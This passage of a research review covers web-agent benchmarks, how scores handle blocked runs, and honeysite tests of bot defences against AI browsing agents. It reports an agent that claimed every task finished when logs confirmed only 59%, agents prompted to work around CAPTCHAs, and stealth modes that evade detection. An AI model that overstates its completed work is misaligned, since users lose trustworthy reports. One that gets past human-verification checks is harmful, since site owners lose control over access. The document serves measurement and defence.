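| Risk | 80.6% → 23.1% | 76.4% → 30.8% | 40.3% → 0.0% |

Only 13 tasks have risk at level 3, so Gemini's 23.1% on them represents three successes. Claude's score drops by 32 to 41 points on each of the other six dimensions. Claude may be about equally weak on all six, but the way the benchmark combines the levels would also produce similar drops.

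Under the rules for the overall level, any task with one dimension at level 3 must have at least two others at level 2 or above. The benchmark therefore has no long task that is otherwise easy, and no simple page with one difficult chart. The average correlation between two dimensions is 0.495, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking, and the correlation between jump depth and reasoning is 0.754. Because tasks get harder in several ways at once, the falling scores can't show that each dimension contributes independently to difficulty, which is what *WebForge* concludes from them.

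Comparing scores with and without screenshots is more informative, because the tasks stay the same. Without screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro had only the text and code of the page. Its score fell from 90.8% to 87.4% on tasks at visual level 1, and from 55.8% to 28.9% on tasks at visual level 3. The visual levels seem to reflect how much an agent needs to see.

### How realistic the generated sites are

WebForge makes reproducible tasks in large numbers but gives up some realism, although it claims to have resolved the trilemma among all three. Its third agent replaces the browser's built-in alert boxes with messages on the page because an alert box can freeze an automated browser, but an agent on a live site may still run into one. The final check rejects a task if the checking agent fails at the same action three times in a row, so it could remove difficult pages along with broken ones.

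The designers acknowledge that the sites, which have no server behind them, can imitate a login but not live prices or several people editing the same document. As evidence that the results carry over to real websites, they cite an independent test of 100 hard web tasks that put Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the same order, but the order of three models would match by chance one time in six.

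The check on the wedding task also ran into a difficulty that wasn't in the plan. The checking agent typed the date in a format the form parsed incorrectly, and the review page showed the year 0516 and a venue price of $0. The agent noticed and went back. The run took 24 steps instead of the planned 17, although the task was only at level 2 for page interaction.

### Changing one control at a time

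A date field can be hard to use even when the rest of the page is easy. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure the difficulty of individual controls on six mock websites in Russian. It keeps the instructions and success conditions fixed and usually swaps one control. For example, an agent booking a train might pick the date from a pop-up calendar in one version and type it into a plain date field in the other. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control.

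The effect of the control is

Δ = S(original) − S(variant),

where S is the success rate on each version. If an agent succeeds in 70% of runs with the calendar and 50% with the date field, Δ is 20 percentage points, and the tasks themselves can't explain the difference. Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published results for individual controls yet. In their overall results, one agent declared every task finished, but the websites' logs confirmed only 59%.

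*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 types of page component, such as date pickers and tables with filters, in 2,910 short tasks. A person needed an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task. Sliders, lists that users reorder by dragging, and bars that resize parts of a page take people only one or two steps, but the agents' average success rate on each was below 60%. In a longer task, an agent that handles each component correctly 80% of the time will get through five in a row only about 33% of the time, if the failures are independent.

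The difficulty of a page can also depend on how the agent reads it and acts on it. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the tasks when it received a text outline of the page and could choose elements by number, but only 48.9% when it had just a screenshot and screen coordinates.

### Difficult pages on open sites

Live sites have far more variety than any of these test pages. In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 139 popular sites and dropped those that block automated visitors or require a login. They explain that keeping these sites would "conflate agent capability failures with environment-level access barriers". They used the remaining 108 sites for 420 tasks and excluded purchases, private account data and actions with real consequences, such as sending emails.

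A CAP task involves, on average, three sites, seven complex actions, such as setting a date range, and four items that require visual understanding, such as reading a chart. In one task, the agent must choose five science-fiction films on IMDb, read their reviews on Letterboxd, look for the original novels on Goodreads, collect papers on AI ethics from Semantic Scholar and find long analysis videos on YouTube. Agents may still meet barriers on sites chosen for being open. In the film task, the agent must make a note of any login wall and continue, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often agents met one.

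On 198 of the tasks, the best system, Manus, had a success rate of 8.0%. Computer science graduate students with up to an hour per task reached only 10.0%. A run counts as a success only if every item on a checklist is correct, and the students usually failed because they left out one requirement. Manus's 8.0% therefore partly reflects long tasks and strict grading. With partial credit, the agent Comet scored 48.0% and the students 35.0%.

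The automatic grader seems slightly generous. In a check of 100 answers, it passed 17, and a human grader rejected four of those.

Xu and colleagues conclude that agents struggle more with perception than with carrying out actions. Comet scored 67.0% on complex actions and 58.0% on visual understanding. The gap was only two to six points for five other systems, and the remaining two had none. The grader judges most actions from the final answer, so an agent that sets a filter correctly but misreads the result could lose credit for both. Some single skills had much lower scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, reading values off charts scored 0.000, and recognising whether part of a page was expanded scored 0.092. Some actions were also very hard, such as choosing a date range, which scored 0.110.

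The hardest sites were cdc.gov, at 0.033, and Google Flights, at 0.048. Sites like these use specialised charts and widgets, and often show the relevant information only after the user filters, drags or hovers. AccuWeather scored 0.139 and Wikipedia 0.131, which Xu and colleagues describe as relatively manageable. But these scores come from a chart of only the ten lowest-scoring sites, so the two may just be the easiest of a hard group.

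Wikipedia was also in the simplest tier of the five-tier test, where agents had to do little more than open the home page and both got perfect scores. A site's difficulty depends heavily on what the agent has to do there. In CAP, a site's score may also be lower because the agent had trouble on another site in the same task.

The commercial agents were tested in November and December 2025, and Xu and colleagues describe the scores as a snapshot of late-2025 systems.

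### Ways of grading difficulty

The simplest way to grade a task is to count its steps. Researchers can do this before any agent attempts the task, but the count can be misleading. An agent may fail to solve a slider that takes only a single drag. In CAP, tasks with high and low scores occurred across the whole range of complexity, measured by the number of complex actions and visual items. In WebForge, tasks with more page changes had lower scores, but they also tended to need harder reasoning.

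Another option is to grade the features of the task and its pages. Garg and colleagues labelled REAL's tasks easy, medium or hard by the planning, steps, constraints and reasoning they required. Such labels depend on judgement, and a page may be harder than its designer intended.

Guan and colleagues therefore measure difficulty again once the page exists. They replay a recording of a person solving the task and collect 24 features, such as the size of the buttons, the space between them and the number of options in a menu. Replaying the recording opens menus and panels that a picture of the page would not show. The difficulty grade doesn't use any agent's results, so researchers can check whether it predicts agents' failures.

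Grading difficulty by observed failure is convenient because the results already exist, but the grade can't then explain those results. If researchers call cdc.gov hard because agents scored 0.033 there, it is circular to say that agents scored 0.033 because the site is hard. Agents could get the same score on trivial pages if the site blocked nearly every run, so on a live site this kind of grade can't separate page difficulty from access barriers. Using one group of agents to set the grade and another to test it wouldn't solve this, because the site might block both.

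Failure rates are still useful for deciding what to test next. Guan and colleagues used them, along with other evidence, to design 912 new tasks around components that agents still struggled with. Low scores on such a set are expected, so they are weak evidence of how hard web pages are in general.

### Combining page difficulty with barriers

Even a good measure of page difficulty can't predict how often an agent will succeed once a site adds barriers. Suppose an agent completes a task in 60% of runs on an open copy of a site and gets past the real site's barriers in 50% of runs. If the two outcomes are unrelated, it will complete the task on the real site about 30% of the time. The rate could be as high as 50% if the agent tends to get past the barriers in the same runs in which it would complete the task, or as low as 10% if it tends to get past them in the runs in which it would fail.

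That calculation also assumes that the barriers don't make the page harder to use and that a difficult page doesn't make the barriers worse. A login uses up steps that the agent may need later. An agent that struggles with a date picker may reload the page many times and trigger a rate limit. Measuring these effects would require testing every combination of page and barrier, which none of these benchmarks does.

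## Blocked runs in live-web benchmarks: excluded, counted or retried

Researchers who build broad live-site benchmarks usually try to avoid access barriers as the CAP team did, by leaving out sites that have them. If one of the remaining sites later adds a bot check that blocks some runs, the researchers can count those runs as failures, exclude them or retry them. This choice can change the same agent's score by ten points.

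### A site that closed after the benchmark began

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, introduced an agent and a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking.com, GitHub and the Cambridge Dictionary. They left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA, citing "technical limitations", and avoided tasks that needed logins to comply with the sites' terms of service. Their agent could take up to 15 steps per task. Human judges passed 59.1% of its runs, and an automatic grader passed 57.1%.

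He et al. sorted the failures in a sample of 300 tasks into four groups. The agent got stuck and ran out of steps in 44.4% of the failures, misread the screen in 24.8%, gave a plausible but wrong answer in 21.8% and didn't follow its instructions properly in 9.0%. There was no group for blocked runs. The agent was told to look for the information elsewhere if it met a CAPTCHA, so a run that was blocked on one site could still count as a success if it found the answer on another.

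The agent completed 65.1% of the 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks. By 2026, the site was blocking at least one research group's agent. *Back to Basics* ran two versions of an agent on the same 43 tasks, and 93% of the 86 runs ended with the agent reporting a Cloudflare check. On each of the other 14 sites, at most 2.4% of runs ended that way.

### Eleven published scores

Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published WebVoyager results and looked up how each team had handled CAPTCHAs and rate limits.

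| Result | Tasks removed | Blocked runs | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager's own agent | None | Unknown | 57% |
| Wilbur | None | Count as failures | 53% |
| Agent-E | None | Count as failures | 73.2% |
| Agent-E, with automatic validation | None | Count as failures | 81.2% |
| Runner H | Unknown | Unknown | 67% |
| Browser Use | 55 | Unknown | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | Unknown | 85.8% |
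| Convergence | 3 | Unknown | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number | Unknown | 83.5% |
| Project Mariner, exploring several paths | Unknown number | Unknown | 90.5% |
| Operator | Unknown number | Unknown | 87% |

Only three results have a known rule for handling blocked runs, and two are for versions of the same agent. The six highest scores come from the group with no known rule. This isn't evidence that those teams left out blocked runs, because the agents and the grading also differed. For example, Browser Use's developers checked by hand only the runs that their automatic grader had marked as failures or couldn't decide, so their corrections could only raise the score.

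Removing tasks can also remove blocked runs from a score. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult. A task on a site that blocks every visit would also look impossible, and a team that removed it would not need a rule for scoring its blocked runs.

The country where an agent is tested can affect what a site shows, but it is known for only three of the results. Both versions of Agent-E were tested in India, and Runner H was tested in the United States.

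### How the rule changes the score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Sites block it on 15, it completes 60, and it fails the other 25 on pages it could open. If blocked runs count as failures, its success rate is 60/100, or 60%. If the researchers exclude them, it is 60/85, or 70.6%. In general,

S(excluded) = S(counted) / (1 − b),

where b is the share of runs that were blocked. With 5% of runs blocked, excluding them makes the score about 1.05 times as high. With 38% blocked, it makes the score 1.6 times as high.

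The 60% figure measures how often the agent finishes a task on these sites, from this network and with this browser. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would want this figure. The 70.6% figure excludes blocked runs, so it is more useful to a developer trying to improve how the agent handles pages.

If every site were open, the agent could score anywhere from 60%, if it failed all 15 blocked tasks, to 75%, if it completed them all. It would score 70.6% only if the blocked tasks were as hard for it as the rest. If they were mostly hotel and ticket bookings with long forms, 70.6% would probably be too high.

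The rule can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose a second agent completes 63 of the same 100 tasks and sites block it only twice.

| | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked runs | 15 | 2 |
| Completed tasks | 60 | 63 |
| Score if blocks count as failures | 60% | 63% |
| Score if blocked runs are excluded | 70.6% | 64.3% |

The second agent is better at finishing tasks overall, and the first seems better at using the pages it reaches. But the exclusions leave the agents with different sets of tasks, 85 for one and 98 for the other. Researchers can avoid this by removing the same tasks for every agent, though this also discards some runs that no site blocked.

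Retrying gives another figure. If the first agent gets into ten of the 15 blocked tasks on a second attempt and completes seven of them, its score rises to 67%. Retries may also let an agent recover from its own mistakes. An agent that has already chosen the wrong dates when a site blocks it gets to start over, while an agent that makes the same mistake on an open site does not.

### Human help and retries in Emergence WebVoyager

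Akkil and colleagues set three rules for their revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager:

- A person may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a site that the task depends on.
- The tester may repeat a run only if it clearly failed for an external reason, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage.
- The tester may not repeat a run that failed because of the agent's own reasoning, navigation or software bugs.

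The rules are meant to keep barriers from affecting the score without expecting agents to solve CAPTCHAs, an expectation Akkil and colleagues consider unrealistic and ethically problematic. They leave open how to score a run that is still blocked after help and retries. A tester also has to decide what caused each failure, which isn't always clear from the page.

Two researchers graded each run against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time. If each had passed runs at random at Operator's success rate of 68.6%, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so the criteria seem to have left little room for interpretation.

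OpenAI had reported 87% for Operator on WebVoyager, 18.4 points above the 68.6% that Akkil and colleagues found. Blocked runs alone could explain the gap only if OpenAI excluded them, Akkil and colleagues counted them as failures, and sites blocked about 21% of the runs (1 − 68.6/87) despite the help and retries. If OpenAI counted blocked runs as failures, the new rules would have tended to raise Operator's score.

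The tasks and the grading changed as well. About 15% of the original tasks asked for facts that a language model may remember, such as the men's 100-metre world record. Akkil and colleagues replaced these with harder tasks. They also named a website in each task and failed any agent that found the answer elsewhere, so an agent could no longer pass by switching sites to avoid a CAPTCHA, as WebVoyager's own agent could. OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks, and its grading method is also unknown. Operator's scores ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site, but a low score could mean either that the agent struggled with a site's calendar or that bot checks blocked it.

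### Online-Mind2Web and its open sites

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) also got much lower scores than those published for WebVoyager, using a benchmark with more sites. They checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the benchmark of saved pages, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 old, rewritten and new tasks on 136 live sites. They excluded tasks that were ambiguous, no longer possible, or on sites whose bot protection stopped agents.

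Tasks are easy if a person needed up to five steps, medium if they needed six to ten, and hard if they needed more. The agents had to start on a given site and could not use Google Search. At least two people judged each run.

On sites chosen for being open, Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. The average success rate fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Operator, the best agent of early 2025, mostly failed at using the page, with 57.7% of its errors involving filters or sorting and 19.6% involving navigation.

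Browser Use scored 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with the 89% its developers reported on WebVoyager. Both benchmarks were built to avoid CAPTCHAs, so blocked runs probably weren't the main reason for the drop. Xue and colleagues attribute it to WebVoyager's easier tasks and unreliable automatic grading. To test whether the tasks were easier, they wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened one result and looked for the answer in it. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks.

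Xue and colleagues plan to replace tasks that become infeasible with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the number of tasks constant, but if a site starts blocking agents and its tasks are replaced, later agents face a slightly different set of websites that is more open to agents.

### Online-Mind2Web after some sites closed

By 2026, several of the sites had barriers again. *Back to Basics* removed any site where at least half of the runs ended with the agent reporting a block, such as a CAPTCHA or an "access denied" page. A CAPTCHA at a login or sign-up step didn't count, because a task might not need an account. The paper chose the reduced set once, without looking at which agents had solved which tasks, and used it for all its main comparisons.

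Nine sites, with 20 tasks in total, met the rule for removal. All eight runs on Google Shopping ended at a block, as did nine of 16 on drugs.com and three of four on Target. On the sites the team kept, agents reported a block in only five of 560 runs, all on apartments.com. These five stayed in the results because the team removed only whole sites.

Adding up the removed and remaining sites gives 36 blocked runs out of 600, or 6%, compared with 38% in *WebHarbor* on the same benchmark. Part of the difference may come from how fast the agents visited. *Back to Basics* ran one task at a time on each site and waited two minutes between tasks, because bot checks became more common as requests from one address increased. The two papers may also have counted blocked runs differently. The 6% is based on the agent's final answer, so it would miss a run in which the agent used up its steps at a bot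 check and never gave one.

If blocked runs count as failures, even an agent that never made a mistake would score about 94% under the first team's conditions and 62% under the second's.

The *Back to Basics* team also ran one agent on both the full and the reduced sets.

| Benchmark | All tasks | Reduced set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | 60.3% of 643 | 69.2% of 536 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 25.7% of 300 | 26.1% of 280 |

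The 8.9-point increase on WebVoyager is not all due to blocking. Of the 107 tasks removed, 43 were the Cambridge Dictionary tasks, 48 were ones other teams had already treated as impossible, and 16 had outdated wording. The agent passed about 388 of the 643 tasks. Even if it had failed every Cambridge task, removing only those would have raised its score to 388/600, or 64.7%.

On Online-Mind2Web, excluding the blocked sites barely changed the score. The percentages correspond to 77 successes on the full set and 73 on the reduced one, so the agent had completed four of the 20 removed tasks. Its 20% success rate on sites the team classed as blocked was not far below its 26.1% on the rest. Removing a whole site therefore also discards runs that got through. The exclusion would raise the score more for an agent that does better on open pages.

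### Counting access failures separately

A benchmark can also keep the blocked sites and report the blocks as a separate kind of failure. *Web Bench*, from 2025, does this for 5,750 tasks on 452 websites. Skyvern, which sells a web agent, created the benchmark with the company Halluminate. They started with the 1,000 most visited websites and removed repeated domains, sites without an English version and sites behind a paywall, but didn't exclude sites for having logins or CAPTCHAs.

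The tasks fall into two groups. In reading tasks, the agent finds information on a site. In writing tasks, it enters data, logs in, provides a second factor or downloads a file. All the agents did much worse on writing tasks. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first overall and on reading tasks, while Skyvern 2.0 came first on writing tasks.

The writing tasks include logins and two-factor authentication as well as forms, so the gap between reading and writing tasks doesn't measure how much harder it is to change something on a page than to read it.

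Skyvern separates agent failures from infrastructure failures. An agent failure means the agent got lost on a page, extracted the wrong information, ran out of steps or wrongly reported that it had finished. An infrastructure failure means the site refused the connection, a CAPTCHA stopped the run, or a login system such as Google's detected a bot. Human review of the results cost about $3,000 per agent.

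Some runs fit both groups. Skyvern describes agents that clicked "Submit" and reported success without noticing that a CAPTCHA had stopped the form from going through. An agent that keeps trying to get past a bot check until it reaches the 50-step limit could likewise count as running out of steps or as blocked. The size of each group therefore depends partly on whether the grader looks for the first problem in the run or the last.

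Skyvern used its own browser service for models that don't come with a browser, so that differences in access wouldn't affect the comparison. It also ran its agent on Browserbase, another browser service, and found that its own service reached more sites and met fewer bot checks. This supports the idea that a success rate depends on both the agent and the browser service. But Skyvern sells products that did well in its own test, so an independent repetition would be valuable. It has published the recorded runs and 2,454 of the tasks, so others can check its judgements.

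### Three treatments in one benchmark

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined several ways of handling barriers. Its 153 tasks on 144 live sites include purchases, appointments and job applications. Software intercepts the final request, so the agent can fill in an entire order without placing it. A person completed every task in the same recording environment before any agents were tested.

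The researchers excluded tasks that require phone codes or identity checks. If a site blocks an agent on one of the remaining tasks, the run normally fails. But it passes if the agent has already completed all the required steps and the block comes at an end point the researchers had allowed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the eight models, at 33.3%, and 68 of the tasks went unsolved by all eight models. A person had completed each task in the same environment, so a site that blocked an agent had probably either reacted to the agent's behaviour or changed its defences since then.

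The low scores can't all be due to blocks. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of the tasks and quit by itself in 85 of its 153 runs. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation step and then failed to submit. The recorded reasons for stopping don't show which runs were blocked. GLM-5, for instance, reached the 30-minute limit in 69 runs. Zhang and colleagues found that in many failed runs the model kept retrying a bot check, looking at the same page or trying to submit, any of which can use up the time.

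### Scores in late 2026

Published live-site scores are for models well behind the newest ones. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 has the best result, 42.33%, using an agent program called SeeAct. It scored 32.00% in a different program. All the listed models date from 2025, and the team has stopped adding new ones while it works on measuring reliability. Operator scored higher in early 2025, at 61.3%, but that was in a different evaluation, and websites may have changed or started blocking agents between the two.

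A more recent comparison by the company Decodo covers 45 agents but doesn't measure success rates. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) reported on it in September. Decodo compared vendors' documentation with practical tests and gave each agent up to 20 points across ten functions, such as filling in forms, switching tabs and completing purchases. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act scored 18, and Fellou and ChatGPT Desktop scored 17 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*). A score of 18 doesn't mean that an agent completes 90% of its tasks, and it can't be compared with the rates above.

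The evidence is better on how well the newest models use pages once they have access. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They worked only from screenshots, on files in a real OneDrive folder. Most of the points models lost came from misreading the screen. The tasks consist of editing files in three programs from one company, so the result may not carry over to hundreds of unfamiliar shopping and booking sites.

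If agents did become that good on ordinary websites, most of the remaining differences in their scores would come from how benchmarks treat blocked runs. An agent that is blocked on 15 of every 100 tasks and completes 98% of the rest would score 98% if blocked runs were excluded and about 83% if they counted as failures.

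## The same page behind different bot defences

The five-tier test couldn't isolate the effect of a barrier because too much else changed along with it. Researchers who run their own websites can avoid this by copying one simple page and changing only the defence on each copy. If a client completes the task on the open copy but not on a protected one, the defence probably caused the failure.

Fayolle and colleagues used this design in early 2026. They set up ten honeysites, websites that researchers build and control to observe automated visitors. One site had no defences, and the other nine each had one or more. The researchers visited all ten themselves and then sent scrapers, scripted browsers and web agents.

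### Ten copies of one page

Every site showed a large clock, a menu and a form with three fields: first name, last name and a short post. The usual task was to fill in the form and submit it. Every client succeeded on the unprotected site, so page difficulty explains few of the failures on the other nine.

The page also displayed an identifier that changed with each visit. A submission counted only if it included the current identifier and the cookie the site had set at the start of that visit. An agent working from a stored copy of the page would have sent an old identifier, and an agent that wrongly reported posting would have left nothing on the server. In the five-tier test, by contrast, the agents recorded their own results.

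Seven of the protected sites tested one type of defence each:

- a robots.txt file
- a filter that rejects known bots by the name their software gives
- reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background score
- a visible CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo
- Anubis, a proof-of-work program
- Turnstile, a mostly invisible check from Cloudflare
- two of Cloudflare's other settings, one against bots in general and one against AI crawlers

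The last two sites both used the robots.txt file and the name filter. One added Prosopo and Anubis, so all its defences were open. The other added Turnstile and the Cloudflare settings.

The clients included three scrapers (cURL, wget and Scrapy) and three browser automation frameworks (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer). The six agents were OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Some agents ran on the researchers' own computers and others in the agent makers' data centres. The researchers tried several agents with more than one model or mode, for 16 configurations in all.

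The study left out ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini because they usually fetched a page with a simple request, as a scraper does. A company's chatbot and its web agent can therefore get quite different results on the same site.

Between January 28 and February 24, 2026, the team started 1,449 visits: 1,079 by agents, 330 by scrapers and scripted browsers, and 40 by people. All the human visits succeeded, which shows that people could get past the defences. But there were only about four per site, from the researchers' own machines, so they can't show how often the defences turn away ordinary visitors. Even pooled across sites, 40 successes out of 40 give a 95% Wilson interval of 91–100% for the success rate.

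### Which clients got through

The table shows how many clients in each class got past each defence.

| Defence | Scrapers (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | Agent configurations (of 16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Name filter | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Anubis | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 14 |
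| Cloudflare settings | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Open-source combination | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cloudflare combination | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The scrapers failed wherever the defence had to run code in a browser. The scripted browsers got past reCAPTCHA v3 and the proof-of-work check, but they stopped when Prosopo or Turnstile presented a challenge, because their scripts had no step for handling one.

A pass on the robots.txt site means something different from a pass on the other sites, because the file is only a request. Scrapy failed there because it obeys such files by default. The clients that passed either ignored the file or never read it. A benchmark that counted these passes as successes would reward agents for ignoring the site owner's request.

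Three of the 16 configurations, belonging to two agents, passed all ten sites. The proof-of-work defence stopped no configurations, which isn't surprising because it is designed to make mass visits require a lot of computation. Prosopo's CAPTCHA stopped the most, with ten configurations failing and two running out of time.

Adding more defences had little extra effect on the agents. The same four configurations passed Prosopo's CAPTCHA and the open-source combination that includes it, so the other defences in that combination changed no outcomes. Six configurations failed the Cloudflare combination. Five of them had failed one of its parts, while the sixth had passed every part separately. The combination may be stricter than its parts, or the result may vary from visit to visit.

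*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) also found that Cloudflare let most agents through, as its bot detection recognised only one of seven browsing agents.

### One mark for many visits

The published results give a single mark for each configuration on each site, not a success rate, and the number of visits behind each mark varies. Each scraper visited each of the ten sites once, while each scripted browser made 100 visits in total. Most agents averaged between five and ten visits per site for each configuration, not counting extra attempts with a second prompt.

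A mark of "success" doesn't mean that every visit succeeded. One agent declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA on one visit, which the researchers counted as a block, but both configurations of that agent have a success mark for the site. If one successful visit is enough, an agent that usually fails can still earn the mark. The chance of at least one success in n independent visits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

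where p is the chance of success on each visit. An agent that gets through only 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five visits with a probability of about 67%.

The marks also combine results from two prompts. The normal prompt told the agent to follow the instructions on the screen, as an ordinary visitor would. If that failed, the researchers used a second prompt that allowed the agent to work around the defence. They used it for 222 of the 1,079 agent visits, or about 21%.

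Fayolle and colleagues report that the second prompt didn't improve the overall success rate, so merging the results probably changed few marks. But the table doesn't show which successes, if any, came from the second prompt. A benchmark would need to separate the results by prompt, because the first tests whether a site admits an agent that behaves like an ordinary visitor, and the second tests whether an agent can get in when its user has told it to ignore the site's refusal.

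The agents also didn't all have the same task. Crawl4AI, which is mainly a tool for collecting content, only had to read the identifier from the page and never received the second prompt. It accounts for three of the 16 configurations.

Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing safety rules against getting around human-verification checks. BrowserUse sometimes found the right element but failed to click it. Both outcomes count as blocks, so the results depend on the agent's policy and its ability to click accurately, as well as on how well the CAPTCHA detects bots.

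Cloudflare stopped 61 visits before they reached the researchers' servers. The researchers knew about these visits because they had started them, but a site operator relying only on server logs would have undercounted the blocked visits.

### Features that promise to avoid detection

Two of the agents, Crawl4AI and BrowserUse, advertise modes meant to make them harder to detect. The researchers tested both agents with and without these modes.

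The agents' special modes did not reliably help them get past bot defences. Both agents passed reCAPTCHA v3 in their ordinary modes, but all four configurations that used a special mode failed it. BrowserUse passed seven or eight of the ten sites without its special mode and five with it. Crawl4AI passed six in its ordinary mode, five in one special mode and seven in another. Fayolle and colleagues conclude that such features often make an agent easier to detect.

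BrowserUse ran in this mode only on the company's own cloud service, and its visits came from network addresses that Google and Cloudflare had blacklisted. Because these conditions changed along with the mode, the lower score could come from the mode itself, the addresses' poor reputation or both.

### The browser and network behind a score

An agent's score on a barrier tier can depend on more than its model. In the honeysite results, five configurations used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and passed 10, 10, 8, 8 and 5 of the ten sites. The page and the defences were the same for all five, so the differences came from the software around the model, the browser, the network or chance.

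Changing the model had less effect. Six pairs of configurations differed only in the model, giving 60 comparisons across the ten sites, and the mark changed in three of them. However, all of these models could fill in a three-field form, and a harder page would probably have shown more difference between them.

Results also depended on the network the scrapers connected from. Cloudflare's bot settings let all three scrapers through, even though each identified itself as an automated tool. The researchers checked the logs and found that the defence was working but blocked only traffic from known data centres. Their visits came from a university, whose addresses they believe have a good reputation. The same scrapers might have been blocked if they had run on a rented server in a data centre.

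A score on a barrier tier therefore measures the whole deployment: the model, the program that controls the browser, the browser and the network. Two people can test the same agent on the same sites and get different scores because one runs it at home and the other in a data centre. This is consistent with Skyvern's finding that the choice of browser service affected how many sites its agent could reach.

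The network a browser connects from also complicates the comparison between Simular and Claude in the five-tier test. All the runs started from one Mac on one Wi-Fi connection, but the agents shared a network only if both their browsers ran on that Mac. If Claude's browsing tools ran on Anthropic's servers, the websites received visits from two different networks, which could explain part of Simular's large lead on logins.

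Ousat and colleagues similarly tested eight agents on one form behind seven defence settings. The results of the background checks depended strongly on the agent's browser and session.

Ousat and colleagues also took more care over the history of their test sites, which matters because reCAPTCHA v3 learns from past traffic. They kept their pages online for more than eight months before the final tests, with ordinary visits several times a week. Fayolle and colleagues began recording traffic on their honeysites 20 days before the first test visit, and they used a random web address to keep people away. Their results for reCAPTCHA v3 may therefore be a poor guide to busy websites that have used it for years. This is less of a problem for the Anubis results, because Anubis's calculation doesn't depend on a site's history.

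Today's results may also change quickly, because defences can let through agents that a site could have recognised. Fayolle and colleagues trained a program to use network and browser data to identify which tool had made each visit, and it was right 99.3% of the time. They trained and tested it on visits from the same set of machines and services, so it would probably do worse elsewhere. But if commercial defences adopted similar methods, many of the successes in the table could become blocks without any change in the agents. Several agents also changed noticeably during the four months of the study.

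### A conflicting result for reCAPTCHA v3

In October 2026, Roundtable, a company that sells a bot-detection product called Proof of Human, tested five detection systems against three AI agents and two scripted bots, with 20 runs for each pairing. reCAPTCHA v3 flagged most of its 60 AI agent runs, whereas in the honeysite study it let through 10 of the 16 agent configurations.

The October result also conflicts with Roundtable's earlier findings. The company's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* states that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents that use real browsers. Agrawal, a Roundtable co-founder, writes in *Guilty until proven human* that reCAPTCHA v3 rated OpenAI's Operator as human with high confidence. ChatGPT Agent also got past it in an earlier Roundtable test, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*.

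Roundtable competes with Google, so it has little reason to exaggerate how many agents Google's product catches. Commercial bias is therefore not an obvious explanation for the change. Several differences between the October test and the honeysite study could explain the conflict.

One is the date, as the two are about eight months apart. Both Google and the agents' developers could have changed their products in that time. Google has also moved reCAPTCHA into a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense, although Ousat and colleagues say the verification process they studied stayed the same.

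How the studies counted results could matter just as much. Roundtable counted each run, while the honeysite study gave each configuration a single mark for all its visits to a site. Suppose reCAPTCHA v3 flags an agent on 80% of its visits. Counting runs gives an 80% detection rate. But if one success in five visits is enough to earn a success mark, the agent has a 67% chance of earning it. Both studies could therefore be reporting the same behaviour.

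Each site sets its own threshold for reCAPTCHA v3 scores, which could also explain the difference. If five visits score 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, a site with the default threshold of 0.5 flags one of them, and a site with a threshold of 0.8 flags four. The honeysites used the default settings. If Roundtable chose a stricter threshold in October, it would have flagged more agents even with the same scores from Google.

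The choice of agents probably doesn't explain the difference on its own. Five of the six honeysite agents passed reCAPTCHA v3 in their ordinary modes. If each agent always got the same verdict, no three of the six would have produced a majority of flagged runs. Roundtable may have used different agents, or the same ones in browsers or on networks that Google trusted less.

The tasks may also have differed. Roundtable's earlier benchmark included short forms, a survey with several questions and a psychological experiment. The longer tasks give a detection system more behaviour to judge than a form with three fields and a button. If the October test used similar tasks, reCAPTCHA v3 had more evidence about each visitor than it had on the honeysites.

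These explanations are compatible with one another, and the totals alone can't show how much each contributed.

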